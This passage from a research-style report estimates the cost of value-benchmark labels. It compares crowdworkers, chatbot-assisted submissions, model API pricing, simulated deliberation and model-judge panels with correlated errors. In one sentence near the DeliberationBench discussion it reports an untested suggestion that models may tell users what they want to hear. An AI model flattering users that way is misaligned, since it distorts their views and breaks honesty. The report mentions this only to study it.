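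A value benchmark can't use the second step, because its items have no correct answers. Removing the people who disagree most with the majority would make the remaining labels look more reliable, but would also remove the disagreement the benchmark is meant to record. Designers have to rely on checks that don't depend on people's values. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three posts in every batch of 30 that told participants which label to choose, and excluded the answers of anyone who failed two of the three. Such checks lengthen the task by about a tenth, but a benchmark can use them on any subject.

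Recent studies with ordinary checks have lost far fewer people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) recruited about 500 people on Prolific at about $12 an hour and kept 465 after an attention check, a loss of 7%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used Connect, and dropping every participant with a quality flag reduced its sample from 165 to 156, a loss of 5%. The 5% somewhat understates the loss, because the sample of 165 already excluded people who had failed the attention or bot checks.

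The cost of each usable label rises slowly at first as x, the share of answers discarded, grows. Discarding 7% of answers adds 8% to the cost, discarding 20% adds 25%, and discarding 56% adds 128%. Spending money to find careful workers therefore saves money only if a fairly large share of answers would otherwise be discarded. A buyer who paid 25% more per hour to cut discards from 7% to zero would lose money.

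The formula also assumes that the buyer pays for every discarded answer. Prolific doesn't charge for people who abandon a study or run out of time, so they shouldn't count towards x. It does require a small payment to anyone a buyer screens out with a custom question, which matters if the benchmark needs an unusual group.

### Answers written by language models

Workers who pass an attention check may still have asked a chatbot for the answer, and estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 people and found signs of language-model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.

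Part of the disagreement comes from the detection method. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) applied two methods to responses from studies run after 2022. Language models used as detectors classified an average of 31% of the responses as AI-generated. The other method, which looked for close resemblance to answers prepared in advance with a language model, flagged 2% to 3%. The true share could be between those figures or outside them.

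A third of workers could have used a chatbot at some point even if only a small share of all submissions involved one. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. AI-assisted submissions were rare, a small number of workers produced most of them, and researchers routinely approved them. This is the most reliable of these estimates of how often workers use AI, because the linked records show what people did and don't depend on self-reports or guesses from the text. However, it misses people who used other chatbots.

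AI agents that complete studies without a person seem to be even less common. The same paper estimates that they make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, compared with only 17% of AI agents. Agents have improved quickly, so a check that worked in early 2026 may not work for long.

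Most of this evidence concerns written answers, where a chatbot saves workers effort. Clicking a number for the chat-history item is quicker than pasting it into a chatbot, so workers have less reason to cheat. But if they do, a click leaves almost no sign of it. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which only works if people type. Asking for a one-sentence reason would provide some text, but half a minute of typing would double the price of the label and give workers a reason to use a chatbot.

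Other precautions cost little. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied an item's text. Xu and Malkin found that such measures reduced the use of language models but did not necessarily improve the quality of the answers. People who would have used a chatbot may give careless answers when they can't.

If a buyer could identify every chatbot answer, replacing them would usually add little to the price. Replacing 10% of answers adds 11%, but replacing 80%, the share Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, would multiply the price by five. Undetected answers do more damage, because the buyer pays the human price for a model's opinion and the benchmark then scores language models partly against another model's answers. Since researchers routinely approve AI-assisted submissions, x in a published budget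 probably excludes most of them.

### The chat-history item at four sample sizes

For an academic buyer on Prolific, with 30 seconds per label, $12 an hour and 7% of answers discarded, one usable label for the chat-history item costs:

(30 / 3,600) × $12 × 1.333 / 0.93 = $0.143

The table below shows the item's cost for different values of K. It also shows the cost if the buyer discarded as many answers as the pronoun study did, and the cost on Connect at that platform's average pay.

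| Labels per item (K) | Prolific, 7% discarded | Prolific, 56% discarded | Connect, 7% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.43 | $0.91 | $0.34 |
| 10 | $1.43 | $3.04 | $1.12 |
| 100 | $14.34 | $30.37 | $11.20 |
| 1,000 | $143 | $304 | $112 |

In the worked budget, the deliberated verdict was based on 80 votes and cost $2,150, including $800 for preparation. The same number of labels would cost $11.47 on Prolific.

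Crowdwork also has fixed costs, which make up nearly all of the total when each item gets only a few labels. If a team spends an assumed $5,000 on instructions, a pilot and analysis for 100 items, that adds $50 per item. Each item then costs $50.43 with three labels and $64.34 with 100, so collecting 33 times as many labels raises the total by only 28%. The number of labels an item needs depends on how precisely the benchmark has to measure opinion, but a team that has already paid for the preparation saves little by stopping at three.

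At 1,000 labels, crowdwork loses most of its price advantage over surveys. The chat-history item would cost $193 on Prolific, including its share of the fixed costs. As one of 100 short items on a shared scale, it would cost $173 from YouGov and $205 from NORC. The survey prices include programming the questionnaire and preparing the data, which a crowdwork buyer has to do. With either survey, a team would still have to write and test its items. For a national sample of that size, it is therefore worth getting a quote from a probability panel, even on a modest budget.

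If the items can't share a scale, a hundred separate questions would cost $503 each from YouGov and $768 each from NORC, while the price on Prolific would stay the same as long as people still needed only 30 seconds per item. Crowdwork is also much cheaper for ten or 100 answers per item, because these omnibus surveys come only in samples of 1,000 or 2,000.

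## Pricing model-generated labels

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the *token*, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost less than output tokens, which it writes. OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the tokens of each kind by their price and adding the results. For one benchmark item, that gives:

cost per item = C × (I × a + O × b) / 1,000,000

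Each model call uses I input tokens and O output tokens, at prices of a and b dollars per million. The number of calls, C, is the number of samples times the number of prompt wordings times the number of models. If the models have different prices, the designer has to calculate each model's share of the cost separately.

Suppose that the chat-history item, its rating scale and the instructions come to 300 tokens, and that the model replies with a number and a little formatting, or ten tokens. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, one label costs:

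(300 × $8 + 10 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.0028

### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023, researchers had ChatGPT sort 2,382 tweets by features such as relevance, stance and topic. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a twentieth of the price on Mechanical Turk, and ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowdworkers on four of the five tasks.

Model-generated labels no longer have one typical price. In May 2026, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimated the cost of labeling one sentence of a restaurant review, assuming about 10,000 tokens per sentence. A model running on the researchers' own hardware, at $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens, would cost at most $0.0025 per sentence. GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive OpenAI model priced at $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens, would cost about $0.36, or 144 times as much. That is only about a third less than the study's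 crowdworkers, who cost about $0.55 per sentence for three labels.

The $0.36 estimate implies roughly 9,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Inputs get this long when the prompt includes worked examples. The study's own labels came from Gemma 3 27B, an *open-weight* model (one anyone can download and run). It was given 30 examples with each sentence and labelled each sentence five times. At December 2026 prices, the same 10,000 tokens would cost about 11 cents with the leading Anthropic or OpenAI model and 4 cents with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

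### Current prices for the chat-history item

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* give identical prices for the two companies' leading models, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Neon at less than half that price. LM Market Cap's *Google AI pricing*, a price-comparison page, lists Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that another company hosts. Larger open-weight models generally cost more to run. The table below shows the cost of 1,000 labels for the chat-history item, first with ten-token answers and then with 2,000 output tokens per label, most of them reasoning, which providers bill at the output price.

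| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 1,000 short answers | 1,000 answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $2.80 | $82.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $2.80 | $82.40 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | $1.05 | $30.90 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.70 | $20.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.04 | $1.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.12 | $0.37 | $0.04 | $0.78 |

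With reasoning, a Fable label costs about 8 cents, 29 times as much as a short-answer label. A usable crowdworker label for the same item costs 14 cents, and a Fable label would cost the same at about 3,500 output tokens. The short-answer prices assume the model replies without reasoning first. Some models don't allow this, so a pilot should record how many tokens the model uses.

Providers offer two discounts. They charge half price for batch jobs, where the buyer waits for the results. This suits a benchmark, since nobody needs the labels immediately. It brings a Fable label with reasoning down to about 4 cents. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists the same discount for the company's other models. Providers also charge much less for cached text, which the model has recently processed. If 8,500 of the 9,000 input tokens in the restaurant-review estimate were the same for every sentence,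 Fable's cache price of $0.20 per million tokens would cut the cost per sentence from 11 cents to under 5. The chat-history item has so little input that caching could save at most a quarter of a cent.

### How many calls an item needs

A model's answer can depend on the question's wording, so a careful designer tries several wordings. If Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each answer the chat-history item in five wordings, with ten samples of each, the 150 calls cost $0.33 with short answers and $9.79 with reasoning. The calls with reasoning are not much cheaper than eighty crowdworker labels, which cost $11.47.

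Some of those calls add little information. In the restaurant-review study, the five runs of Gemma had an average agreement score of 97 out of 100 on the easier task and 90 on the harder one, well above the crowdworkers' scores on both. Repeated samples mostly measure how consistent one model is, so the tenth will usually match the first nine. Cutting the samples from ten to two would reduce the cost with reasoning to $1.96 per item. Any savings would probably be better spent on different wordings and models.

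Small models are a cheap way to add variety. In *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation*, Liu and Hou (2026) had 12 open-weight models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, label 12,277 segments of scientific abstracts as background, method, finding and so on. The models' labels were not strongly correlated, and combining them came close to GPT-4's accuracy at about 3% of its cost. But for these abstracts Liu and Hou used GPT-4's own labels as the correct answers, so the result shows that small models can imitate a larger one cheaply. On a value item, a similar pool could reproduce a large model's opinion without getting any closer to the public's.

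The 3% includes the cost of reruns, which the token formula omits. The small models often gave answers in the wrong format, and Liu and Hou reran every such answer. If a share y of a model's answers is unusable, the buyer has to divide the cost by 1 − y, just as a crowdwork buyer does for careless workers. Google Cloud doesn't charge for requests that end in a technical error, but it does charge for badly formatted answers.

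### What list prices leave out

People's time can cost far more than the model's fees. According to *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the linguists Morin and Marttinen Larsson spent $104 on fees to have GPT-5 classify over 140,000 lines of text, which is less than a tenth of a cent per line. They also put considerable effort into writing prompts that covered unusual cases. Even two days of that work, at an assumed $50 an hour, would have cost $800, nearly eight times the fees.

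Prompt development may be getting cheaper. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* used one basic prompt for more than 40 model configurations without refining it, and the best model, the open-weight Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. That study had an answer key, but the designer of a value benchmark needs human labels for a sample of items to find out whether a prompt works. The study also recommends validating on samples at every stage of a project.

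The budget below covers 100 items like the chat-history item, with the 150 calls and reasoning described above. It assumes a week of prompt development and five rounds of trial runs on 20 items. For validation, 100 crowdworkers label each of 20 items, and a researcher spends 20 hours setting this up and analysing the results. Amounts are rounded to the nearest $10.

| Part of the budget | Cost |
|---|---|
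| Final labels | $980 |
| Trial runs | $980 |
| Prompt development, 40 hours | $2,000 |
| Crowdworker labels for validation | $290 |
| Validation work, 20 hours | $1,000 |
| Total | $5,250 |

Each item costs about $52, and less than a fifth of that is for the final labels. Collecting 100 crowdworker labels for every item would cost $64, so using the model saves very little at this size. Replacing the 150 calls with a single short answer from Fable would cut the token bill to less than a dollar, but the item would still cost $33.

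Models have a clearer advantage in large benchmarks. With 10,000 items and the same preparation, the total cost per item would be 33 cents for one short Fable answer and $10.21 for the 150 calls with reasoning. Crowdwork would cost 93 cents per item with three labels and $14.84 with 100. Twenty items would be a weak check on a set that large, but validating 200 would add only about 26 cents per item.

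A designer who uses a model also depends on a product that may soon change. OpenAI already marks an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 as deprecated, meaning it plans to withdraw it, and Anthropic had to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 temporarily. Saved labels remain usable after a model disappears, but if the benchmark needs new items, another model may judge them differently. To keep one standard, the designer would have to relabel the old items too, which in the budget above means another $980 plus the time to recheck the prompts. The crowdworkers' validation labels would still be usable.

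Labels can come from different models even within a single run. Fable 5.2 passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, although API customers have to set this up themselves. If a benchmark asked whether a chatbot should explain how to modify a virus, that label might come from a different model than the label for the chat-history item. Recording which model answered each call costs nothing and makes such cases easy to find.

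Prices also change. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than the previous version, but the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon doubled when Google's introductory discount ended on 30 November 2026. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* argues that AI companies currently sell their services at a considerable loss. If so, list prices understate what the labels cost to produce. The budget for a year-long project should therefore allow for price increases.

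An organisation that hosts an open-weight model itself can rerun the same model later, without the risk that a provider will withdraw it or raise the price. Self-hosting seldom saves money on a benchmark of ordinary size, though. The 15,000 calls in the budget above would cost about $12 with a hosted Gemma 4 31B, while one day of an engineer's time to install the model would cost $400, before hardware. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* notes that its model needed high-memory graphics processors, and *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* says a university cluster would probably cost more than the commercial fees its author paid. Self-hosting makes more sense for a group that already has the machines or can't send its items to an outside company.

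### The price of a simulated deliberation

A designer can also have several models discuss an item before giving a verdict. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which three models debate a question for four rounds and write at most 2,048 tokens per answer. If A models debate for R rounds, write L tokens each time and reread the whole discussion before every round, they use:

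output tokens = A × R × L

input tokens = A × (R × I + A × L × R(R − 1)/2)

I is the length of the original prompt. The last part of the input formula grows with roughly the square of the number of rounds, so long debates become expensive mainly because the models reread earlier rounds. For the chat-history item, three models and four full-length rounds produce 24,576 output tokens and 114,192 input tokens. At Fable's prices, that costs $1.90, 23 times as much as one label with reasoning.

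Another approach gives one model a set of *personas*, descriptions of imaginary citizens for it to speak as. Suppose ten groups of eight personas replace the ten groups of eight people in the worked budget for deliberation. Each persona speaks five times, at 150 tokens a turn, roughly what a person says in 45 seconds. Before each turn, the model rereads 1,000 tokens of briefing and persona description along with everything the group has said. At the end, each persona reads the full discussion and votes.

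| Method for the chat-history item | Calls | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label with reasoning | 1 | $0.08 | $0.03 | Under $0.01 |
| Three models, four rounds | 12 | $1.90 | $0.71 | $0.02 |
| Ten groups of eight personas | 480 | $19.47 | $7.30 | $0.28 |

The human groups cost $1,350 in honoraria, moderation and recruitment, about 70 times as much as the personas on Fable. The $300 briefing would still be necessary. If the personas reasoned for 2,000 tokens before every turn and vote, the Fable price would rise to about $58.

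Debates cost less if they end as soon as the models agree. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, chosen because they had divided commenters most. Each debate could last up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed immediately on 66.1% of the disputes and later on another 24.5%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed immediately on 53.6% and never on 17.4%. These debates averaged between 1.5 and 2.4 rounds, so stopping at agreement would save at least two-fifths of the calls needed to run all four rounds every time.

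The same experiment raises doubts about whether the extra rounds are worth their cost. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of the 1,000 disputes, while Gemini changed its verdict in 41.2%. The agreed verdict was therefore almost always GPT-4.1's first answer, which a single call would have supplied. When the models answered in turn instead of simultaneously, the order also strongly influenced GPT-4.1 and Gemini. A designer could average out this effect by running every order, but that doubles the cost with two models and multiplies it by six with three.

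### Does debate improve the answer?

Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench: When Do More Voices Hurt?*, compared three deliberation methods with a simpler one. Their benchmark, which is unrelated to Hewitt and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, contains 270 questions that test factual knowledge, reasoning and specialist expertise, each with a reference answer. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each drafted an answer. In the simple method, the stronger GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked the best. In the deliberation methods, a model ranked the drafts with their sources hidden, scored them against criteria, or judged a debate in which an assigned defender argued for each draft. Kaushal and Singh ran every method three times with different random seeds.

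| Method | Average tokens per question | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best single draft | 6,400 | 82.5% |
| Debate | 15,884 | 13.8% |
| Blind ranking | 6,323 | 3.2% |
| Scoring against criteria | 8,346 | 0.6% |

Kaushal and Singh estimate that deliberation takes 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computing as the simple method. Their token counts show a wider range, since blind ranking uses about as many tokens as the simple method and debate uses 2.5 times as many. The difference in money is small. Even with every token priced at Fable's output rate, a debate would cost 64 cents and the simple method 26 cents.

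The gap in win rates probably exaggerates the weakness of debate. GPT-4o picked the best draft in the simple method and then judged which method had won, so it was often judging its own choice. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged instead, it agreed with GPT-4o 68.4% of the time, and 78.1% of the time where the simple method had won. The four win rates also add up to about 100%, which suggests they are shares of a single contest, so the simple method probably did not beat debate by 82.5 to 13.8 head to head. None of the five drafting models was a leading one even at the time, and the results might differ with the models of late 2026.

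For questions with a correct answer, the experiment is still a good reason to try the simple method before paying for a debate. Debate did not do better on hard questions. Where the drafts disagreed most, debate won 15.1% of the time against 71.3%. Those questions are the closest equivalent to disputed value items.

Kaushal and Singh's results are much weaker evidence about value verdicts. The chat-history item has no reference answer, so when a model picks the "best" of five verdicts, the choice reflects the model's own values, and the designer could have prompted the model for a verdict directly. A single winning answer also can't show how opinion divides. If 34% of people support a proposal after deliberating, the designer needs a method that produces 34%, and Kaushal and Singh did not test for this.

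Groups of personas produce split votes, but 80 personas don't supply 80 independent opinions. *Can LLMs deliberate?* ran 1,980 discussions among groups of five model agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The quality of discussion was about the same as among people (2.94 against 2.98 on the paper's scale), but the diversity of perspectives was far lower (6.5 against 18.8). The agents' views also spread further apart during discussion, whereas people's views moved closer together. Adding personas is cheap, but it would do little to increase diversity if they all draw on the same narrow set of views. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) concludes that simulated deliberation differs from real deliberation "not in fidelity but in kind", which implies that longer discussions and better models wouldn't close the gap.

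A designer can at least check cheaply whether the discussion has any effect. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests whether agents change their positions because of what other agents say or would change them anyway. For the chat-history item, having the 80 personas read the briefing and vote without a discussion would cost 67 cents on Fable. If the votes matched those cast after a discussion, the remaining $18.80 would not have changed the result.

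The paper also compares its simulation with a real Deliberative Poll, a kind of check that can cost far more than the simulation. If a published poll covers similar questions, the designer needs only a few days to analyse its results. Otherwise, new human deliberations on ten items, with ten groups per item, would cost about $92,000 at Involve's prices.

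## Deciding when a cheaper label can stand in for a deliberated one

One answer to the chat-history item costs about a third of a cent from a leading model, 14 cents from a crowdworker and, in the worked budget, $27 from a participant in a deliberation. These prices are comparable only if the answers are to the same question. A designer who wants current opinion needs only a survey. The problem arises when a benchmark is presented as measuring the public's considered judgment but the budget covers only cheaper labels.

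### Random error and the gap that remains

A survey can miss the deliberated verdict for two reasons. One is random error, which depends on who was sampled and shrinks as the sample grows. The other is a systematic gap between what people think before and after deliberating, which a larger sample does not reduce.

Suppose that 60% of the public agree with a proposal before deliberation and 45% afterwards. The table shows how surveys of different sizes would perform if the benchmark is meant to measure the deliberated 45%.

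| Respondents | Random error | Typical distance from 45% | Chance of reporting a majority in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 21.6 points | 63% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 15.8 points | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 15.1 points | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 15.0 points | Over 99.9% |

The typical distance combines the two errors:

distance² = gap² + p(1 − p)/K

Here p is the share in favour before deliberation and K is the number of respondents. The distance is always at least 15 points, and increasing K only makes the survey more likely to find the wrong majority.

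The same reasoning shows how many deliberated votes a survey can replace. Deliberated votes have random error but no gap, so a survey of unlimited size is about as accurate as n deliberated votes, where

n = q(1 − q)/gap²

and q is the share in favour after deliberation. In the example, n is 11, fewer than two tables of eight. The 80 votes in the worked budget would do much better, with a typical error of 5.6 points, though they too would report a majority in favour about 16% of the time. If the gap were only three points, a very large survey would be worth about 275 deliberated votes and would be the better purchase.

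On the chat-history item, support fell by 9.7 points at the Meta forum, turning a lead for supporters into a majority against. A survey of any size therefore estimates the deliberated result about as well as 24 deliberated votes, or somewhat more votes if part of the fall had causes other than deliberation.

A designer could measure the average gap between cheaper and deliberated labels on a few items, then subtract it from the cheaper labels on the rest. This might work within one subject, such as climate policy, where nearly all the significant changes in the 2021 poll went the same way. It would not work across subjects whose gaps differ in direction, because the average could be close to zero while individual labels were off by 10 or 15 points.

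### Conversations with a model as cheap deliberation

A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot might bring people's answers closer to those they would give after a group discussion, at a much lower cost. The best evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues' DeliberationBench, which compares how people's opinions change in such conversations with how they changed in Deliberative Polls. It was designed to test whether models influence their users legitimately, but its data are also relevant to whether the conversations could supply labels.

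The benchmark's 65 proposals, which include the chat-history item, cover 12 topics and come from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. (The paper's supplement lists all 65, but the counts in its table of topics add up to 63. The missing two appear to be questions that asked people to place themselves between two opposing views.) The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans on Prolific and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

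The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and participants sent an average of 6.6 messages. About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the model had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the 0–10 scale for the political proposals and 1.30 points for those about chatbots.

Across proposals, the average shifts were positively associated with the shifts in the original polls, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot ones (p = 0.01). There was no such association among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so what mattered seems to have been discussing the topic, not merely using a chatbot. The match is unlikely to be chance, but a label also requires the shifts to be equally large, which these p-values don't measure. If a conversation moved the 60% in the earlier example down to 55%, opinion would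 have moved in the right direction, but the majority would still be wrong.

The spread of opinion also changed in the wrong direction. The standard deviation of people's ratings rose by 0.11 for the political proposals and 0.10 for the chatbot ones, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) but hardly changed in the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, though they did not test this.

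The method would be a cheap way to buy labels. If the conversation and both surveys took a total of 15 minutes at $16 an hour, each person would cost $4 and rate five or six proposals. Eighty labels would then cost about $60 per item, plus a few dollars in model fees, compared with $1,100 for participants in video groups with automated moderation. But the distribution would probably be too wide for a benchmark that needs to show how opinion divides, and the party gap would remain.

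As with written mediation, the reference answers would carry the influence of a language model. Using a different company's model for the conversations would not remove that influence, because the six models shifted opinion in very similar ways. Participants rated the models quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment, but no difference in their effect on opinion remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Conversations with models are therefore better suited to pilot work, such as finding items on which opinion moves easily, than to producing the reference answers.

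### Correcting cheap labels with a few deliberated ones

Another option is to buy deliberated verdicts for some items and use them to correct cheap labels on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how much this can save.

In their setup, the model under test scores 1 on an item if its answer matches the trusted label and 0 if it doesn't. A *judge*, usually another model, supplies a cheap label for every item, which gives a second, less reliable score. The correction measures the judge's error on the items that have both labels:

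corrected score = judge's average over many items + average of (trusted score − judge's score) over the items with both

Suppose a model scores 76% on 5,000 items using the judge's labels. On the 200 of these items that also have deliberated verdicts, it scores 75% using the judge's labels and 79% using the verdicts. Adding this 4-point difference to the full score gives a corrected score of 80%. This estimate is right on average, but its precision depends mainly on the 200 items with verdicts, however many the judge has labelled.

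The correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the trusted score and the judge's score. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the trusted scores at least half the time but no more often than the tested model is right. In that case, the correction can't cut the number of trusted labels by more than half.

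The table applies their formula to a model that matches the deliberated verdict on 80% of items. Without a judge, 200 deliberated verdicts would measure that agreement rate to within about 5.5 percentage points.

| Judge | ρ² | Multiplier | Verdicts needed to match 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees 80% of the time; rejects 15% of right answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones | 0.18 | 1.22 | 165 |
| Agrees 80% of the time; rejects 25% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones | 0.38 | 1.60 | 125 |
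| The theoretical limit for a judge no better than the model | 0.50 | 2.00 | 100 |
| Agrees 95% of the time; rejects about 4% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones | 0.72 | 3.54 | 57 |

The second judge makes the most useful kind of errors for its accuracy but still falls short of the limit. A judge can approach the limit only when the tested model is nearly perfect. The limit doesn't apply to the last judge because it is much better than the model. Dorner and colleagues ran tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies. They found multipliers above two only when leading models judged a far weaker one, except that the multiplier slightly exceeded two when a judge gave probabilities instead of firm answers.

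Even a modest multiplier is worth having when trusted labels are this expensive. Excluding fixed costs, a deliberated verdict costs $1,650 in the worked budget, so the first judge would save about $58,000 and the second about $124,000. The same verdicts can also correct the scores of every model the benchmark tests. But a project that would need hundreds of deliberated verdicts without a judge will still need at least a hundred or so with one.

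The result depends on several assumptions, which deliberated verdicts only partly meet. Each answer has to be scored as right or wrong, which works for a majority verdict but not for a percentage in favour. The limit of two also holds for judges that give probabilities, at least with the standard correction. The trusted items have to be a random sample of the whole benchmark, so a set of published polls chosen for convenience doesn't qualify. The judge's task also has to be about as hard as the tested model's. That is plausible here because both have to work out what people would decide after deliberation, and a new model may well be better at this than the older model judging it.

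The proof applies to any cheap source of labels, including people. If a survey majority matches the deliberated verdict less often than the tested model does, survey labels can't reduce the number of deliberated labels needed by more than half either.

Leaving out the correction is risky even with an accurate judge. If a judge agrees with the trusted scores 85% of the time, its error can reach 15 points in either direction, so in the worst case it can reliably rank only models more than 30 points apart. The ranking can even reverse on support-or-oppose items, because if every tested model is right wherever the judge is right, a better model disagrees with the judge more often and gets a lower score. Survey labels could have this effect on the chat-history item, where a model would lose a mark for giving the deliberated verdict.

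A later paper, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), improves on the correction by restricting the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range. This adds a little bias but makes the estimate vary less. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when it also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few trusted labels, which is usually the case with deliberation. If the remaining error were all random, a 30% reduction would have the same effect as adding about 40% more trusted labels.

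No version of the correction fixes individual labels. The correction can show, for example, that a model gives the deliberated verdict on 80% of items, but not which items those are.

### Why more models add little

If one model is an unreliable judge, a panel of several might seem safer. That depends on whether the models make different mistakes. When the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

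effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on language-inference questions (such as whether one sentence follows from another), each labelled by 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

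The panel also did no better than its best single judge, beating it by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and losing by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the others. When all nine judges agreed on the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

In September 2026, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li) repeated the exercise with 32 models from ten companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared open-weight judges with leading commercial ones on pairs of chatbot replies. The table gives the effective votes, calculated with the formula above.

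| Panel | Task | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 judges | Language inference, three datasets | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Li and colleagues: 32 judges | Language inference, three datasets | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Li and colleagues: 32 judges | Toxicity of online comments | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 10 open-weight judges (5 models, 2 prompts each) | Choosing the better reply | 0.21 | 3.5 |
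| Hossain and colleagues: 3 leading models from different companies | Choosing the better reply | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 11 judges of both kinds | Choosing the better reply | 0.19 | 3.8 |

This formula measures only whether a judge matches the majority label. A value benchmark may need to capture how people's answers divide, so Li and colleagues also compared the panel's split of answers with the human split. On language inference, the 32 judges matched the human split as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn annotators would. On toxicity, the task closest to a value question, they did as well as 1.5 annotators. Doubling the panel to 64 would add the equivalent of about 0.1 annotators at most.

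Choosing judges carefully works better than adding them. Li and colleagues took small panels and replaced one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate but less similar ones. The panels then matched the human split more closely and became slightly more accurate. On toxicity, a panel of five chosen this way did as well as all 32. They chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

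Newer models still seem to share mistakes. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Adding open-weight models gave more independent votes but slightly lower accuracy than the three leading models alone.

Correlated errors can also make differences between two tested systems look more certain than they are. This can happen when an analysis treats ten judges' labels of the same 100 items as 1,000 separate observations. In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference this way but not when they counted each item once.

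Human labelers also make correlated errors on ambiguous items. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models provide on the same questions. None of these studies used deliberated verdicts, but adding votes does not reduce a bias that all the models share, just as it does not reduce the gap between survey and deliberated opinion. A model panel for the chat-history item is therefore mainly useful for showing whether the models disagree, and their agreement is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

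### Where models do match people

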